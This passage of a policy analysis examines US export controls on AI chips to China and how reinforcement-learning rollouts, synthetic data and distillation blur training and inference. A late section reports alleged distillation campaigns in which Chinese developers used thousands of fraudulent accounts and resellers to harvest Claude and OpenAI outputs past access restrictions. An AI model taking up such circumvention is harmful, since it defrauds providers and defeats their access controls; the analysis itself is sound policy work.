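BIS also addresses training in the promises it requires when a buyer rents its chips to others. The cloud company and its customers may not pass on weights trained on the chips to end users not disclosed in the license, unless BIS agrees. They also may not give military, weapons-related or blacklisted users remote access to any algorithm trained on the chips. BIS evidently expected customers to train models on H200s and tried to control who received the results. Read literally, the condition on weights would prevent a Chinese developer from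 training on rented H200s and publishing the weights for anyone to download. It would not bind a developer that bought H200s purely for its own use.

The rule caps the total TPP of each product shipped to China and Macau at half of what American customers have received since the product went on sale. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could receive 500,000. Running together at 40% of peak performance, those chips would complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about six days. Connecting that many chips so efficiently would be extremely difficult, but the cap is clearly not designed to prevent frontier training. BIS says the conditions are meant to keep China's computing capabilities from exceeding those of the United States and to protect supply for American users.

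Applicants must also list any remote customers from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries that they intend to serve. The laboratory test checks only whether a sample of each shipment has the arithmetic speed, memory and link speed stated in the application, and these are the same whatever the chip is used for.

The rule also treats Chinese companies differently according to where they want the chips. BIS reviews applications to send H200s to China case by case, but it still presumes it will deny a license to send the same chip to a Chinese-owned data center in, say, Malaysia. This is hard to justify as a way of controlling use, because a data center in Malaysia would be easier for American officials to inspect than one in China, and the Malaysian government could shut it down.

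### Customer: the rule of November 2026

Exporters have needed a license to ship advanced chips to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad since before the diffusion rule. BIS (2026) restated the requirement in guidance dated May 31. Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains that the decision not to enforce the diffusion rule left this older requirement in place.

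BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through the cloud was not subject to its export regulations, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley. A Malaysian company with no Chinese parent could therefore lawfully import chips and rent them to a Chinese developer.

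The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 narrows this gap by controlling the shipment of chips, without declaring rental to be an export. An exporter needs a license if it knows that the chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, and said it was meant to prevent companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the existing restrictions.

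Several provisions make the threshold harder to avoid. Morrison Foerster explains that it applies to a single data center or to several linked ones that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. It also applies when an operator changes the use of chips it already has. An operator that imported 5,000 H100s for local customers would need a license before turning 1,000 of them over to a Chinese company. Data centers that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Operators and exporters must also check who directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers.

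BIS's stated aim for the restrictions is to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's term for AI.

The license requirement itself, as Morrison Foerster and Wiley describe it, depends on where the customer is headquartered and the amount of computing power. It makes no general distinction between training and inference. A data center serving a Chinese company needs a license above 12 million TPP and does not need one below that level, whether it trains models or only runs finished ones.

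Twelve million TPP, or about 760 H100s, is not much for inference. Running at 10% of peak, those chips would generate about 32 billion tokens a day from a model with 100 billion active parameters. A service handling a trillion tokens a day would need about 30 times as many. So the rule restricts a large chatbot at least as tightly as a training run.

For training, however, the threshold allows more than experiments. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which do arithmetic nearly as fast as H100s. That cluster is roughly 2.7 times the threshold, so a developer could repeat the run on 760 H100s in about five months without triggering the rule. V3 dates from the end of 2024 and is no longer close to the frontier.

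A company might also rent 700 H100s in each of ten unconnected data centers. These would be much less useful for ordinary pretraining than a single cluster of 7,000, but the split would hurt inference far less. Counting only linked sites together might therefore favor inference slightly, by accident. But if an operator routed queries among its sites to balance the load, they would probably be legally linked and have to be counted together.

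The rule's other main provision now requires exporters to get licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, partner countries where Commerce sees a higher than normal risk of diversion. Companies headquartered in the United States can receive chips there without a license as long as the exporters file reports. This exemption favors American-run data centers, but neither it nor the reporting duty depends on whether the company trains or serves models at the site. Gulf countries have separate arrangements, such as the license-free access that BIS (2026) gave the government of the United Arab Emirates and approved companies in July.

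### The exemption for recommendation systems

One exception does depend on use. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts recommendation systems used by online shops and social media companies. These systems predict which product a shopper will buy or which video a viewer will watch to the end, and rank the choices accordingly. ByteDance's TikTok depends on one. Without the exemption, a Chinese-owned shop or video service with many foreign users might need a license to keep ranking its products or videos from a data center near those users.

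This exemption distinguishes between kinds of model, not between training and inference. Companies retrain recommendation systems frequently because new products and videos appear every day and users' tastes change, so an exemption that covered only the finished system would be of limited use. If the exemption also covers retraining, BIS has permitted much training that poses little threat to the American lead in general-purpose models, while leaving inference on language models subject to the threshold.

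An inference-only rule could use the same legal form. BIS would keep the general license requirement for large amounts of computing power and exempt the commercial serving of finished models, perhaps with a duty to keep records. The rule would face a similar difficulty, because the chips that rank videos can also train a language model. Someone would have to check that customers who claim the exemption are using the chips as they say they are. A change of use would probably end the exemption, but only if the operator noticed it.

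The details may still change, as BIS will accept public comments until January 19, 2027. Morrison Foerster suggests that companies in the industry comment on the 12 million threshold and how BIS adds sites together. The firm also expects disputes over the government's view that some earlier rental arrangements were already unlawful.

Congress may also act. On January 12, 2026, the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would expand BIS's authority to cover foreign users' cloud access to controlled chips, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026). BIS could then regulate chip rental directly, instead of through hardware shipments. *Lawmakers Look for Trump's Approval to Move on Stricter AI Chip Export Controls* (Washington Sun, December 2026) reported that, as of December 3, Congress was considering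 stricter chip controls in the annual defense bill.

### What would count as frontier training

A rule that exempted inference, or that forbade only frontier training, would have to define what it still forbade. The ordinary meaning of frontier training depends on a developer's aim and on the best existing models, which makes it difficult to apply as law. Officials would have to establish what the developer intended, and the best existing capability changes with every major release. A limit on training compute avoids both problems, because a developer can calculate the compute before a run starts.

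A rule that limits training computation must specify which computation counts. Suppose a company downloads a published model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, then trains it further with 5 × 10^24. If the rule counts only new computation, the company's total is a tenth of the original model's, although its model may be better. A developer could also keep each run below the limit by dividing one long run into several shorter ones, each starting from the previous run's weights.

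Counting all the computation behind the weights creates the opposite problem. If a published model took 2 × 10^26 operations to train, a hospital that used another 10^20 to adapt it to medical records would count as doing frontier training under a limit of 10^26. A sensible definition would probably add the computation that a developer and its affiliates had used on a set of weights to the computation they inherited, and apply only when the new computation exceeded some minimum. It would then cover a large training run divided into smaller ones without covering the hospital's work.

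A limit on the final training run would also leave experiments unrestricted. Developers test designs and data on many smaller runs before they commit to a large one, and much of the improvement comes from these tests. A limit on a developer's total training compute would cover them, but officials would then need to see the developer's work in every data center it used.

### How a fixed threshold ages

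Even a careful definition becomes outdated if the number in it stays the same. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that, because algorithms become more efficient, reaching a given level of performance takes about a sixth as much computation each year as the year before. If a model required C operations at the start, an equally capable model t years later requires about C / 6^t.

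A model that took 10^26 operations to train in January 2025, when BIS chose that figure for the diffusion rule, would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later, 2.8 × 10^24 after two years and less than 5 × 10^23 after three. If the limit stayed at 10^26, a developer that trained a model just under it in January 2027 would have one that would have taken 36 times as many operations with the methods of January 2025.

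In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on December 4, 2026, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10^26 operations in training. Some of those models advanced the frontier. A foreign data center could have trained them on exported American chips without breaking a rule that defined frontier training as a run above 10^26 operations. The diffusion rule's control on weights would not have covered them either.

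The sixfold figure is an average and may not apply equally to every developer. A developer without Anthropic's methods would need more computation for the same result, so a fixed limit may still restrain weaker developers after it has stopped restraining the leaders. How long that lasts depends on how quickly methods spread. The threshold could also become too broad. If leading developers make their largest runs much larger, a limit of 10^26 will eventually restrict the training of fairly ordinary models that are no longer at the frontier.

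Kaplan still considers compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is compatible with the threshold becoming outdated, because a developer with more chips can run more experiments, find better methods and then need fewer operations for the final run. This suggests that a limit on how many chips a developer controls would stay effective longer than a limit on any one run.

### Thresholds that move

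One remedy is to define frontier training relative to the largest run so far, for instance as anything above a tenth of it. The limit would then rise as the largest runs grew, but officials would need to know how large those runs were. Kaplan wrote that public estimates of the training compute for Claude models have typically been too high. If officials believed that the largest run had used 5 × 10^26 operations when it had really used 8 × 10^25, they would set the limit at 5 × 10^25, which would permit a run more than half as large as the biggest in the world. Developers could report the true figures to the government in confidence, but publishing a limit based on them would reveal roughly how much compute the leading company had used.

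BIS could instead divide the limit by six each year. This would keep a given level of capability out of reach for longer, which makes sense if the concern is a particular danger, such as help with biological weapons. It makes less sense if the aim is to preserve a lead, because the frontier would have moved on. The limit would also become very difficult to enforce. After three years, a limit that began at 10^26 would have fallen to about 4.6 × 10^23, and 760 H100s could complete a run of that size in about 18 days.

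In the diffusion rule, BIS made the threshold for closed weights adjustable so that the control would not cover closed models less powerful than the best open ones. Restricting those models would have achieved little, because anyone could download a better one. The same principle applied to training would permit any run that was unlikely to surpass the best published model. This would avoid useless restrictions, but developers, including Chinese companies, could raise the limit on their next models by publishing powerful ones.

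Officials might also measure capability and forbid training models that score close to the best on a set of tests. This rule comes closest to the ordinary meaning of frontier training, and improvements in efficiency would not weaken it. But nobody knows a model's score until the developer has trained it, and by then the developer has the weights. Such a test would be more useful for deciding whether to renew a customer's access than whether to ship the chips.

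The November rule has an advantage over all of these definitions because an exporter can check the amount of hardware in advance. But its threshold of 12 million TPP, or about 760 H100s, would also become outdated as training became more efficient. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations. If efficiency improved sixfold a year, then after two years a run of 2.8 × 10^24 operations would give the same result and take only about three and a half months. To offset such gains, BIS would have to lower the threshold to 2 million TPP (about 126 H100s) after one year and to about 21 H100s after two. The rule would then apply to almost any Chinese company that ran a modest AI service abroad.

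## Reinforcement learning and synthetic data: training that runs as inference

The thresholds above treat training as a single activity that a data center either does or does not do. Reinforcement learning (RL) is harder to classify because it alternates between running a model and changing its weights, and these steps can happen on different machines in different countries. Developers also use models to generate training data for other models, which is inference even though the data is used only for training.

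### One step of reinforcement learning

Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for distributed training, has published detailed accounts of its RL runs. Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025), in *INTELLECT-3*, describe training a model with 106 billion weights, of which 12 billion are active for each token. Each step had four parts:

1. Machines holding the current weights made 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, which gave 4,096 rollouts. Each rollout could run to 65,536 tokens, including its prompt. This part is inference.
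2. Graders scored the attempts. In mathematics, a program compared the final answer with the correct one, and a small language model rechecked the answers that the program had marked wrong. For programming problems, the software ran up to 15 tests. When a language model does the grading, this part is inference too.
3. A separate group of machines processed the rollouts and calculated how to change each weight. Only this part changes the weights.
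4. Software sent the new weights to the generating machines, which carried on with them.

The update depends on how each attempt's score compares with the average for the same problem. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts succeed and earn one point each. The average is 0.25, so a successful attempt scores 0.75 above average and a failed one 0.25 below. The update makes the tokens of the successful attempts more likely and those of the failed ones less likely. If all 16 succeed or all 16 fail, every score equals the average and the group adds nothing to the update. Developers discard such groups, but only after using computing power to generate them.

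The machines that generate rollouts do not have to wait for the trainer. In INTELLECT-3, they switched to new weights mid-rollout, so several versions of the model might contribute to a single rollout. The software discarded rollouts that involved more than eight versions. When Senghaas and colleagues turned off mid-rollout switching, each step took more than twice as long.

### How much of the work is inference

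Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating it. If the trainer uses every generated token once, generation takes 2 of every 8 FLOP, or 25%, and training takes the other 6.

Generation's share of chip time is much larger because chips run less efficiently when generating text than when updating the model. If they reach 5% of peak speed when generating and 40% when updating, generation takes 2 / 0.05 = 40 units of chip time and updating takes 6 / 0.40 = 15, so generation accounts for 40 of 55 units, or about 73%. The result is sensitive to these assumptions. Somala's estimates, 10% for generation and 30 to 50% for training, would put the share between 50 and 63%. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* assumes 15 to 35% of peak for pretraining and 5 to 20% for RL as a whole, because so much of RL is inference.

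INTELLECT-3's RL stage used 60 machines with eight H200 chips each, and the team measured the best throughput with 44 machines generating and 16 training. That also puts generation at 73% of the chips, but the agreement is partly luck, because the share depends only on the ratio between the two efficiencies, and both were probably lower than assumed. A step took about 1,500 seconds, so even if all 4,096 rollouts had reached the maximum length, the rules of thumb would put generation at about 1% of peak speed and updating at about 10%. That calculation leaves out discarded rollouts and attention, which takes substantial compute at such lengths.

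An earlier Prime Intellect run, in which volunteers' machines around the world generated the rollouts, used far more inference. Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) report in *INTELLECT-2* that inference took about 4.5 times as many FLOP as training, or 82% of the total. By the rules of thumb, that would mean generating 13 to 14 tokens for each token the trainer used. They name filtering as a key reason for such ratios, since they kept generating rollouts until they had a full batch of problems with both successful and failed attempts. The table shows how discarding rollouts changes each measure.

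| Tokens generated per token trained on | Generation's share of FLOP | Share of chip time (10% and 40% of peak) | Share of chip time (5% and 40% of peak) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 57% | 73% |
| 4 | 57% | 84% | 91% |
| 13.5 | 82% | 95% | 97% |

A legal limit on training compute would therefore have to specify whether it includes generation. A limit that excluded generation would have covered less than a fifth of the computation in INTELLECT-2's RL run.

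Generation's share may also grow as models take on longer tasks. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, considers tasks that take a model more than a million tokens to attempt. If the grader reports only success or failure, the model gets at most one bit of information from the whole attempt. But Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that there is little data on how RL scales, and that developers have probably made RL much more efficient since the first reasoning models.

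### Rollouts from scattered machines

Machines that generate rollouts rarely need to exchange data with one another, so they do not need to be in the same building. INTELLECT-2 tested how far apart they could be by letting anyone contribute a machine, and a consumer graphics card could be enough. The team started from QwQ-32B, a published reasoning model with 32 billion weights, and updated it on a central cluster they controlled.

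After each step, relay servers sent the volunteers 62 gigabytes of new weights, which took 14 minutes on average. In the main run, enough checked rollouts for another batch were ready about 29 minutes later, while the trainer needed about 21 minutes for its part of a step. To keep the trainer busy, Jaghouar and colleagues let it learn from rollouts generated with weights at least two steps old. In earlier tests on a model with 1.5 billion weights, even a four-step delay did not reduce the model's scores during training.

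The team also had to guard against volunteers cheating by running a smaller model. Each volunteer's machine submitted a compact fingerprint of the model's internal calculations with its rollouts, and a trusted machine recalculated a sample to check them. Checking was up to 100 times faster than generating because the checker could process a finished text in parallel, as a chip does when it reads a prompt.

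INTELLECT-2 was only slightly better than QwQ-32B, the model it started from. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and from 66.1 to 67.8 on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. On AIME 2025 it barely changed, and on a test of following instructions it fell from 83.4 to 81.5. Jaghouar and colleagues note that QwQ-32B had already gone through extensive RL, which left less room for improvement. The run is therefore good evidence that scattered machines can supply a trainer with data, but it does little to show that the method can produce a frontier model.

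For INTELLECT-3, Prime Intellect moved the whole process to a single cluster of 512 H200s with fast links. Even there, each machine generating outputs ran as an independent server, and Senghaas and colleagues found that throughput rose in proportion to the number of machines. INTELLECT-3 scored 88.0 on AIME 2025, against 82.0 for GLM-4.5-Air, which another developer had trained from the same base model.

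A commercial run has since come much closer to the frontier. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how Cursor, which makes a programming tool, adapted the Chinese developer Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, a published model with 1.04 trillion weights. Fireworks AI ran the inference on clusters in the United States and Europe. After every training step, the trainer uploaded the changes in the weights, only a few gigabytes, to ordinary cloud storage. Each inference cluster downloaded the changes and rebuilt the model, so it needed no direct connection to the trainer.

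Composer 2 scored 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark, up from 36.0 for Kimi K2.5 and close to the 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, the score rose from 47.3 to 61.7. Some of the gain came from further pretraining on code before RL, so these scores do not isolate the effect of the rollouts. They do show that a company could train a model that competed with the best coding models of March 2026 while spreading rollouts across two continents.

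The updates are small because most weight changes are too small to affect the next rollout. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) explain in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that trainers keep precise copies of the weights, but the model usually runs on copies rounded to 16 bits. In the 16-bit format they studied, rounding erases a change to a weight w if the change is smaller than about |w| / 256. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008. A typical RL step changes a weight by about 0.000003, so the rounded weight would change only after roughly 26 steps in the same direction.

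In experiments on models with up to 7 billion weights, about 99% of the rounded weights stayed the same from one step to the next. Sending only the weights that changed cut the traffic more than a hundredfold and still gave the generating machines exactly the same model. For a model with 7 billion weights, a trainer sends about 140 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that the generating chips could then stay 90% busy on a connection of 0.2 gigabits per second, instead of 20.

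Other developers have adopted similar designs. *AuroraRL* (2026) describes a system with one central trainer and several types of rollout machines spread across regions and cloud providers. It sends about 1% of the weights at each step and lets the rollouts lag one step behind. Some developers still prefer fast links. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training the Laguna models with the trainer and the generating machines on separate groups of chips that shared a high-speed network. Even complete updates are quick on such a network. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) cites a Moonshot AI system that updates a trillion-weight model across thousands of chips in about 20 seconds.

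### RL's share of frontier training

These methods would matter little if RL were still a minor stage of training, as it was at the beginning of 2025. *How well does RL scale* estimates that RL added only about 1% to the training cost of the first reasoning models. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that spending on RL was "small for all players" (quoted in the newsletter Signal to Noise).

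That changed within months. xAI reportedly used about as much compute for RL as for pretraining on Grok 4, released in July 2025. Ord puts the model's post-training, the work that follows pretraining, at about 10^26 FLOP, but doubts that it improved performance much. OpenAI seems to have gained more from RL. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL environments and RL for science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of progress came from RL and other post-training. This also helps explain how GPT-5 could surpass GPT-4.5 with less training compute, which Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* examines.

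The figures for 2026 support the same conclusion but are less precise. Cursor says that 85% of the compute for Composer 2.5, the successor to Composer 2, went into additional training and RL on top of an open model, and it does not give separate figures for the two. Signal to Noise puts post-training at 80% of the compute for frontier models, but that figure is secondhand and covers more than RL.

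If RL takes half of a training run's chip time, and rollouts take 73% of that, about 36% of the run's chip time is inference. If RL accounted for all of the 85% that Cursor reports, inference's share would be 62%. An inference-only rule that allowed rollouts could therefore allow a third or more of the work of training a frontier model.

### Synthetic data and distillation

RL requires regular contact between the machines generating outputs and the trainer, but training on synthetic data, which is written by a model, does not. One site runs a finished model on a long list of problems, a filter keeps the good answers, and a second site trains another model on them. This is distillation, with the first model as the teacher and the second as the student. The teacher's weights never change, and the second site does not have to send anything back.

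Before INTELLECT-3's RL stage, Senghaas and colleagues trained the base model this way on about 217 billion tokens of examples. Both main sources included reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with published weights. At roughly four bytes per token, the examples take up less than a terabyte and would fit on a portable drive, so limiting the links between data centers would not prevent their use.

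Generating synthetic data takes more FLOP than training on it when the teacher model has more than three times as many active weights as the student. If generation runs at 5% of peak and training at 40%, as assumed earlier, generation takes about 89% of the chip time when the teacher is exactly three times the student's size, even if the student learns from every answer. The share is higher if a filter rejects most of the answers.

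A developer can also use its own model as the teacher. Ord writes that OpenAI reportedly generated training data for o3 by running o1 many times, and he regards repeated rounds of this as a possible route to self-improvement. Using more computation on each problem, or filtering the answers strictly, can produce answers better than the model's usual output, and the next model learns to give such answers directly. Without either step, the student would tend to be somewhat worse than its teacher.

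Export policy is difficult to apply here because a site generating training data looks like an ordinary model service. A Malaysian data center running a published model for a Chinese customer may be answering questions from the customer's users or writing training examples for the customer's next model, and the computation is the same in both cases.

### What American developers reported in 2026

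Chinese developers may not need to host the teacher model if they can use an American company's service. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published on February 23, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of collecting outputs from its Claude models. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the developers allegedly went through resellers. One reseller network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

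MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about programming and using software tools. Anthropic says when it released a new Claude model during this campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Moonshot AI accounted for more than 3.4 million exchanges and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning. DeepSeek accounted for only about 150,000, but in some of them it asked Claude to grade answers against a set of criteria, which made Claude the scorer in DeepSeek's RL loop.

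OpenAI made a similar accusation that month. According to Just Security, it told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had bypassed its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs. Just Security counted three leading American developers making such disclosures. TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had not publicly answered Anthropic's allegations or responded to media requests by publication. Fortune (2026) asked where standard industry practice begins. Anthropic calls distillation a common and legitimate method that developers use to make smaller versions of their own models, but it objects to competitors using fraudulent accounts to copy a model it does not offer them.

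Anthropic also argues that these developers' recent progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. The number of exchanges supports this claim better for MiniMax than for DeepSeek. A single INTELLECT-3 step produced 4,096 rollouts, so at one grade per rollout, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would cover only about 37 steps. A few well-chosen examples can still be valuable, but Anthropic did not measure how much the exchanges improved any of the Chinese models. It also has a commercial interest in the question and has long supported export controls.

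Its claim that distillation on this scale requires advanced chips, and so strengthens the argument for controls, is only partly convincing. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens of useful output, the total would be 32 billion tokens. Training a model with 32 billion active weights on them would take about 6 × 10^21 FLOP. The 760 H100s that a data center can provide to Chinese customers under the November 2026 rule would finish in about six hours at 40% of peak speed. If the exchanges were ten times as long, training would take less than three days. Chip controls matter more when a developer uses the outputs to create tasks for a large RL run, which Anthropic says is one purpose of such campaigns.

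### Whether control of large clusters would be enough

Defenders of an inference-only rule can accept all this and still argue that the rule would work, because pretraining the base model and calculating the updates both require clusters of many closely linked chips. If the rule denied a rival those clusters, the rival could generate as many rollouts as it liked but couldn't train a model on them.

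The argument is strongest for pretraining. INTELLECT-2, INTELLECT-3 and Composer 2 all began with a model that another developer had trained, and the RL methods described here would not have produced those starting models. The savings that Miahi and Belilovsky found also depend on RL's unusually small changes to the weights, so they would not carry over to pretraining at higher learning rates. However, several of the strongest published base models are Chinese, and export rules cannot withdraw them. A company that starts from one of these could still do RL under a ban on pretraining.

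The update stage is harder to assess because its size depends on how many rollouts the developer discards. INTELLECT-3 needed only 128 H200s for this stage, about a sixth of the November rule's threshold. A frontier run would need many more. The table gives the number of H100s needed to complete a 10^26 FLOP RL run in 90 days, assuming the same efficiencies of 5% and 40%.

| | Each generated token used once | INTELLECT-2's ratio of inference to training |
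|---|---|---|
| Chips generating rollouts | 65,000 | 213,000 |
| Linked chips calculating updates | 24,000 | 5,900 |
| Updating as a share of all chips | 27% | 3% |

The objection is therefore partly right, since even the smaller cluster is almost three times as large as the one DeepSeek used for V3. But the developer could generate the rollouts elsewhere, and only 3 to 27% of the run's chips would then need to be in a linked cluster. A country that could not assemble 90,000 advanced chips in one place might well manage 24,000.

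The update cluster may not have to be in one place either. Miahi and Belilovsky also tested several trainers that ran separately for eight steps before combining their results, and sent only the changes large enough to affect the rounded weights. This cut traffic between trainers more than a hundredfold compared with ordinary training. The models learned as well as they did under an established method for training across distant machines, which sends far more data. The experiments used small models and mathematics problems, so they do not establish that the method works at the frontier.

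Slow connections would be a weaker barrier to rollouts than to ordinary training. Under the one-megabit-per-second cap proposed for sealed groups of chips, INTELLECT-2's full weights would take almost six days to arrive, but an update a hundredth of that size would take about 80 minutes.

How much the remaining barrier matters depends on who has the chips. If American companies sell inference chips into China, the buyer can generate rollouts on them and calculate updates on Chinese chips or hardware it already owns. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, it can keep the update cluster at home and exchange text and small weight updates with the rented machines. But it would have to put its unreleased weights on a foreign operator's hardware, which some developers may be unwilling to do. In a partner country that hosts American models, the developer generating rollouts might be American.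 Washington may not object to this, but a general ban on rollouts would also prevent it.

### What a rule would have to forbid

One way to restrict rollouts is to limit how often a model's weights can be replaced. INTELLECT-3's training run updated the weights about 58 times a day, whereas a chatbot's operator might update them every few weeks. A limit of one update a week would badly disrupt this form of RL. But it would also catch cloud customers who often retrain their models for other purposes, such as a shop that retrains its recommendation system every night or a bank that updates its fraud detector every hour. The limit would not affect synthetic data generation, because the teacher's weights stay the same.

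Regulators could instead restrict what the generating machines send back. The INTELLECT-3 trainer uses the probability that the generating machine assigned to each token, and Composer 2's inference servers also send back which parts of the model processed each token. Ordinary chatbot users need neither, though software developers sometimes use token probabilities to judge a model's confidence. A ban on sending such data abroad would be easy to avoid, since Jaghouar and colleagues recalculated the probabilities on their own cluster.

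RL also typically involves making many attempts at one problem and scoring them, but services that use test-time compute often do the same. Coding agents, for example, test their work and try again if the tests fail. Companies also score repeated attempts when choosing between models. According to *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report*, a single group of machines handled customers' requests, automated evaluations and RL rollouts. A rule against scored attempts would have restricted all three.

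Only a rule about how outputs are used would cover RL, synthetic data and distillation together. It would prohibit anyone from training a frontier model on text generated with the exported chips. Such a rule would leave most services alone while they run, but their legality would depend on what someone did with the text later. A programming service might record which suggestions its users accepted and train its next model on those records months afterwards, which would make every one of those sessions an RL rollout. People also publish AI-written text, which ends up in the web data that developers collect for pretraining.

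BIS already uses a similar condition in its rule for H200 exports, which limits who may receive weights trained on rented chips. It could extend that condition to model outputs and exempt small quantities, so that a company could still distill a large model into one that costs less to run for its own staff. A cloud operator in a third country could write the condition into its contracts, but for chips sold into China, American officials would largely have to trust the buyer to comply.

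Another option is to allow rollouts but count them towards the developer's limit on training compute, wherever they run. Counted this way, INTELLECT-2's RL run would be 5.5 times as large as its updates alone. The rule would not affect ordinary services unless their operator trained on the outputs. But the developer would have to report its work at every site, and a Chinese company that generated rollouts in Malaysia and updated the weights in Shanghai would have little reason to report that the two were connected.

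## What serving capacity adds after training

An inference-only rule would let buyers run a finished model with as much computation as they liked. They could use the computation to serve more people, get better answers from the same weights, or run software agents that do research, including on how to train the next model.

### Longer reasoning, repeated attempts and teams

The simplest method is to let a model reason for longer. It writes out intermediate steps before its answer, which lets it notice mistakes and try another approach. Ruiloba Portilla's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (2026) reports that on three tests of science and mathematics, an ordinary model of similar scale would have needed ten times as much training compute to match a reasoning model. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) finds strong evidence that progress accelerated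 on three of four capability measures and attributes this to reasoning models.

Ruiloba Portilla plotted public test results against the number of tokens that models generated. To score 70% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, leading models trained with about 10^25 FLOP needed about 111,000 tokens, while those trained with about 10^24 FLOP needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 25, but the two counts differ by a factor of only about 14. Both factors fit an older estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting training compute by a factor of ten requires 10 to 100 times as much inference compute.

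Using more inference to make up for less training takes less extra computation than the increase in tokens suggests. A developer that trains with a tenth of the compute usually builds a smaller model too. By Ord's rule of thumb, the model has about a third as many weights, so each token takes about a third of the computation. Fourteen times as many tokens would then take only about 4.5 times as much computation.

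Longer reasoning eventually stops helping. In every half-year of releases that Ruiloba Portilla examined, scores flattened past some number of tokens, although newer models could usually benefit from more. The gain from extra tokens also depends on the model and the task. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with about nine times the compute of gpt-oss-20b, and the larger model scored higher at every setting. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, a tenfold increase in tokens raised the larger model's score about five times as much as the smaller one's. On tau2-bench, which tests agents that use tools, the smaller model gained more, perhaps because the tasks were easy enough for it.

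A system can also make many attempts and keep the best one. If a model solves a problem on 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 40% with 10 attempts and 92% with 50. The system still has to recognize the successful attempt. If its checker accepts every correct answer but also 5% of the wrong ones, nearly half of the accepted answers are wrong, and making more attempts does not change that proportion. Extra inference therefore helps most when a program can verify the answer, as in much of mathematics and programming. Ruiloba Portilla did not study repeated attempts, which may still help after longer reasoning has stopped helping.

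In a team of agents, several copies of a model work on parts of a task in parallel and exchange results. A single task can take hundreds of model calls, Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap*. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment from April 2026 in which parallel agents studied how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. In about a week, two human researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best the strong model could do. The agents closed 97% of it in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, and people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The experiment also compared the agents with people rather than with a single agent, so it does not show how much the teamwork added.

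### Ord's analysis: inference in deployment

Ord published an analysis of these changes in February 2025 and revised it that October, adding events from the months between. In the revision, Ord uses GPT-5 as the level at which pretraining might stall and considers what Grok 4's large RL stage implies. The revision also covers California's new AI safety law and a European code of practice that requires developers to account for inference compute.

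Suppose first that most of the extra inference goes into serving customers rather than training. A model that needs 100 times as much computation per task can do only a hundredth as many tasks on the same chips. The first systems to match human workers might cost more than the workers, which would give governments and safety researchers time to study the systems before they had much economic effect. Each additional customer would also cost AI companies more to serve, and customers who paid more would get better answers.

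Stolen weights would be worth less, and openly published weights would matter less, because whoever used them would still have to pay for the inference. Ord makes an exception for someone who needs only a few very good answers, such as a person trying to build a biological weapon, because that person could afford to spend heavily on each one. If a shortage of chips limits what a rival can do with stolen or published weights, exporting inference chips to that rival removes part of the protection.

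Ord also expects less need for very large data centers, because operators can spread inference over many smaller sites. Governments could then learn less about frontier models by watching the largest sites, and customer checks and chip export controls would probably do less to limit the spread of AI. This seems right for controls aimed at large clusters, but a limit on total chips could become more important, because a country's results would depend more on its computing power.

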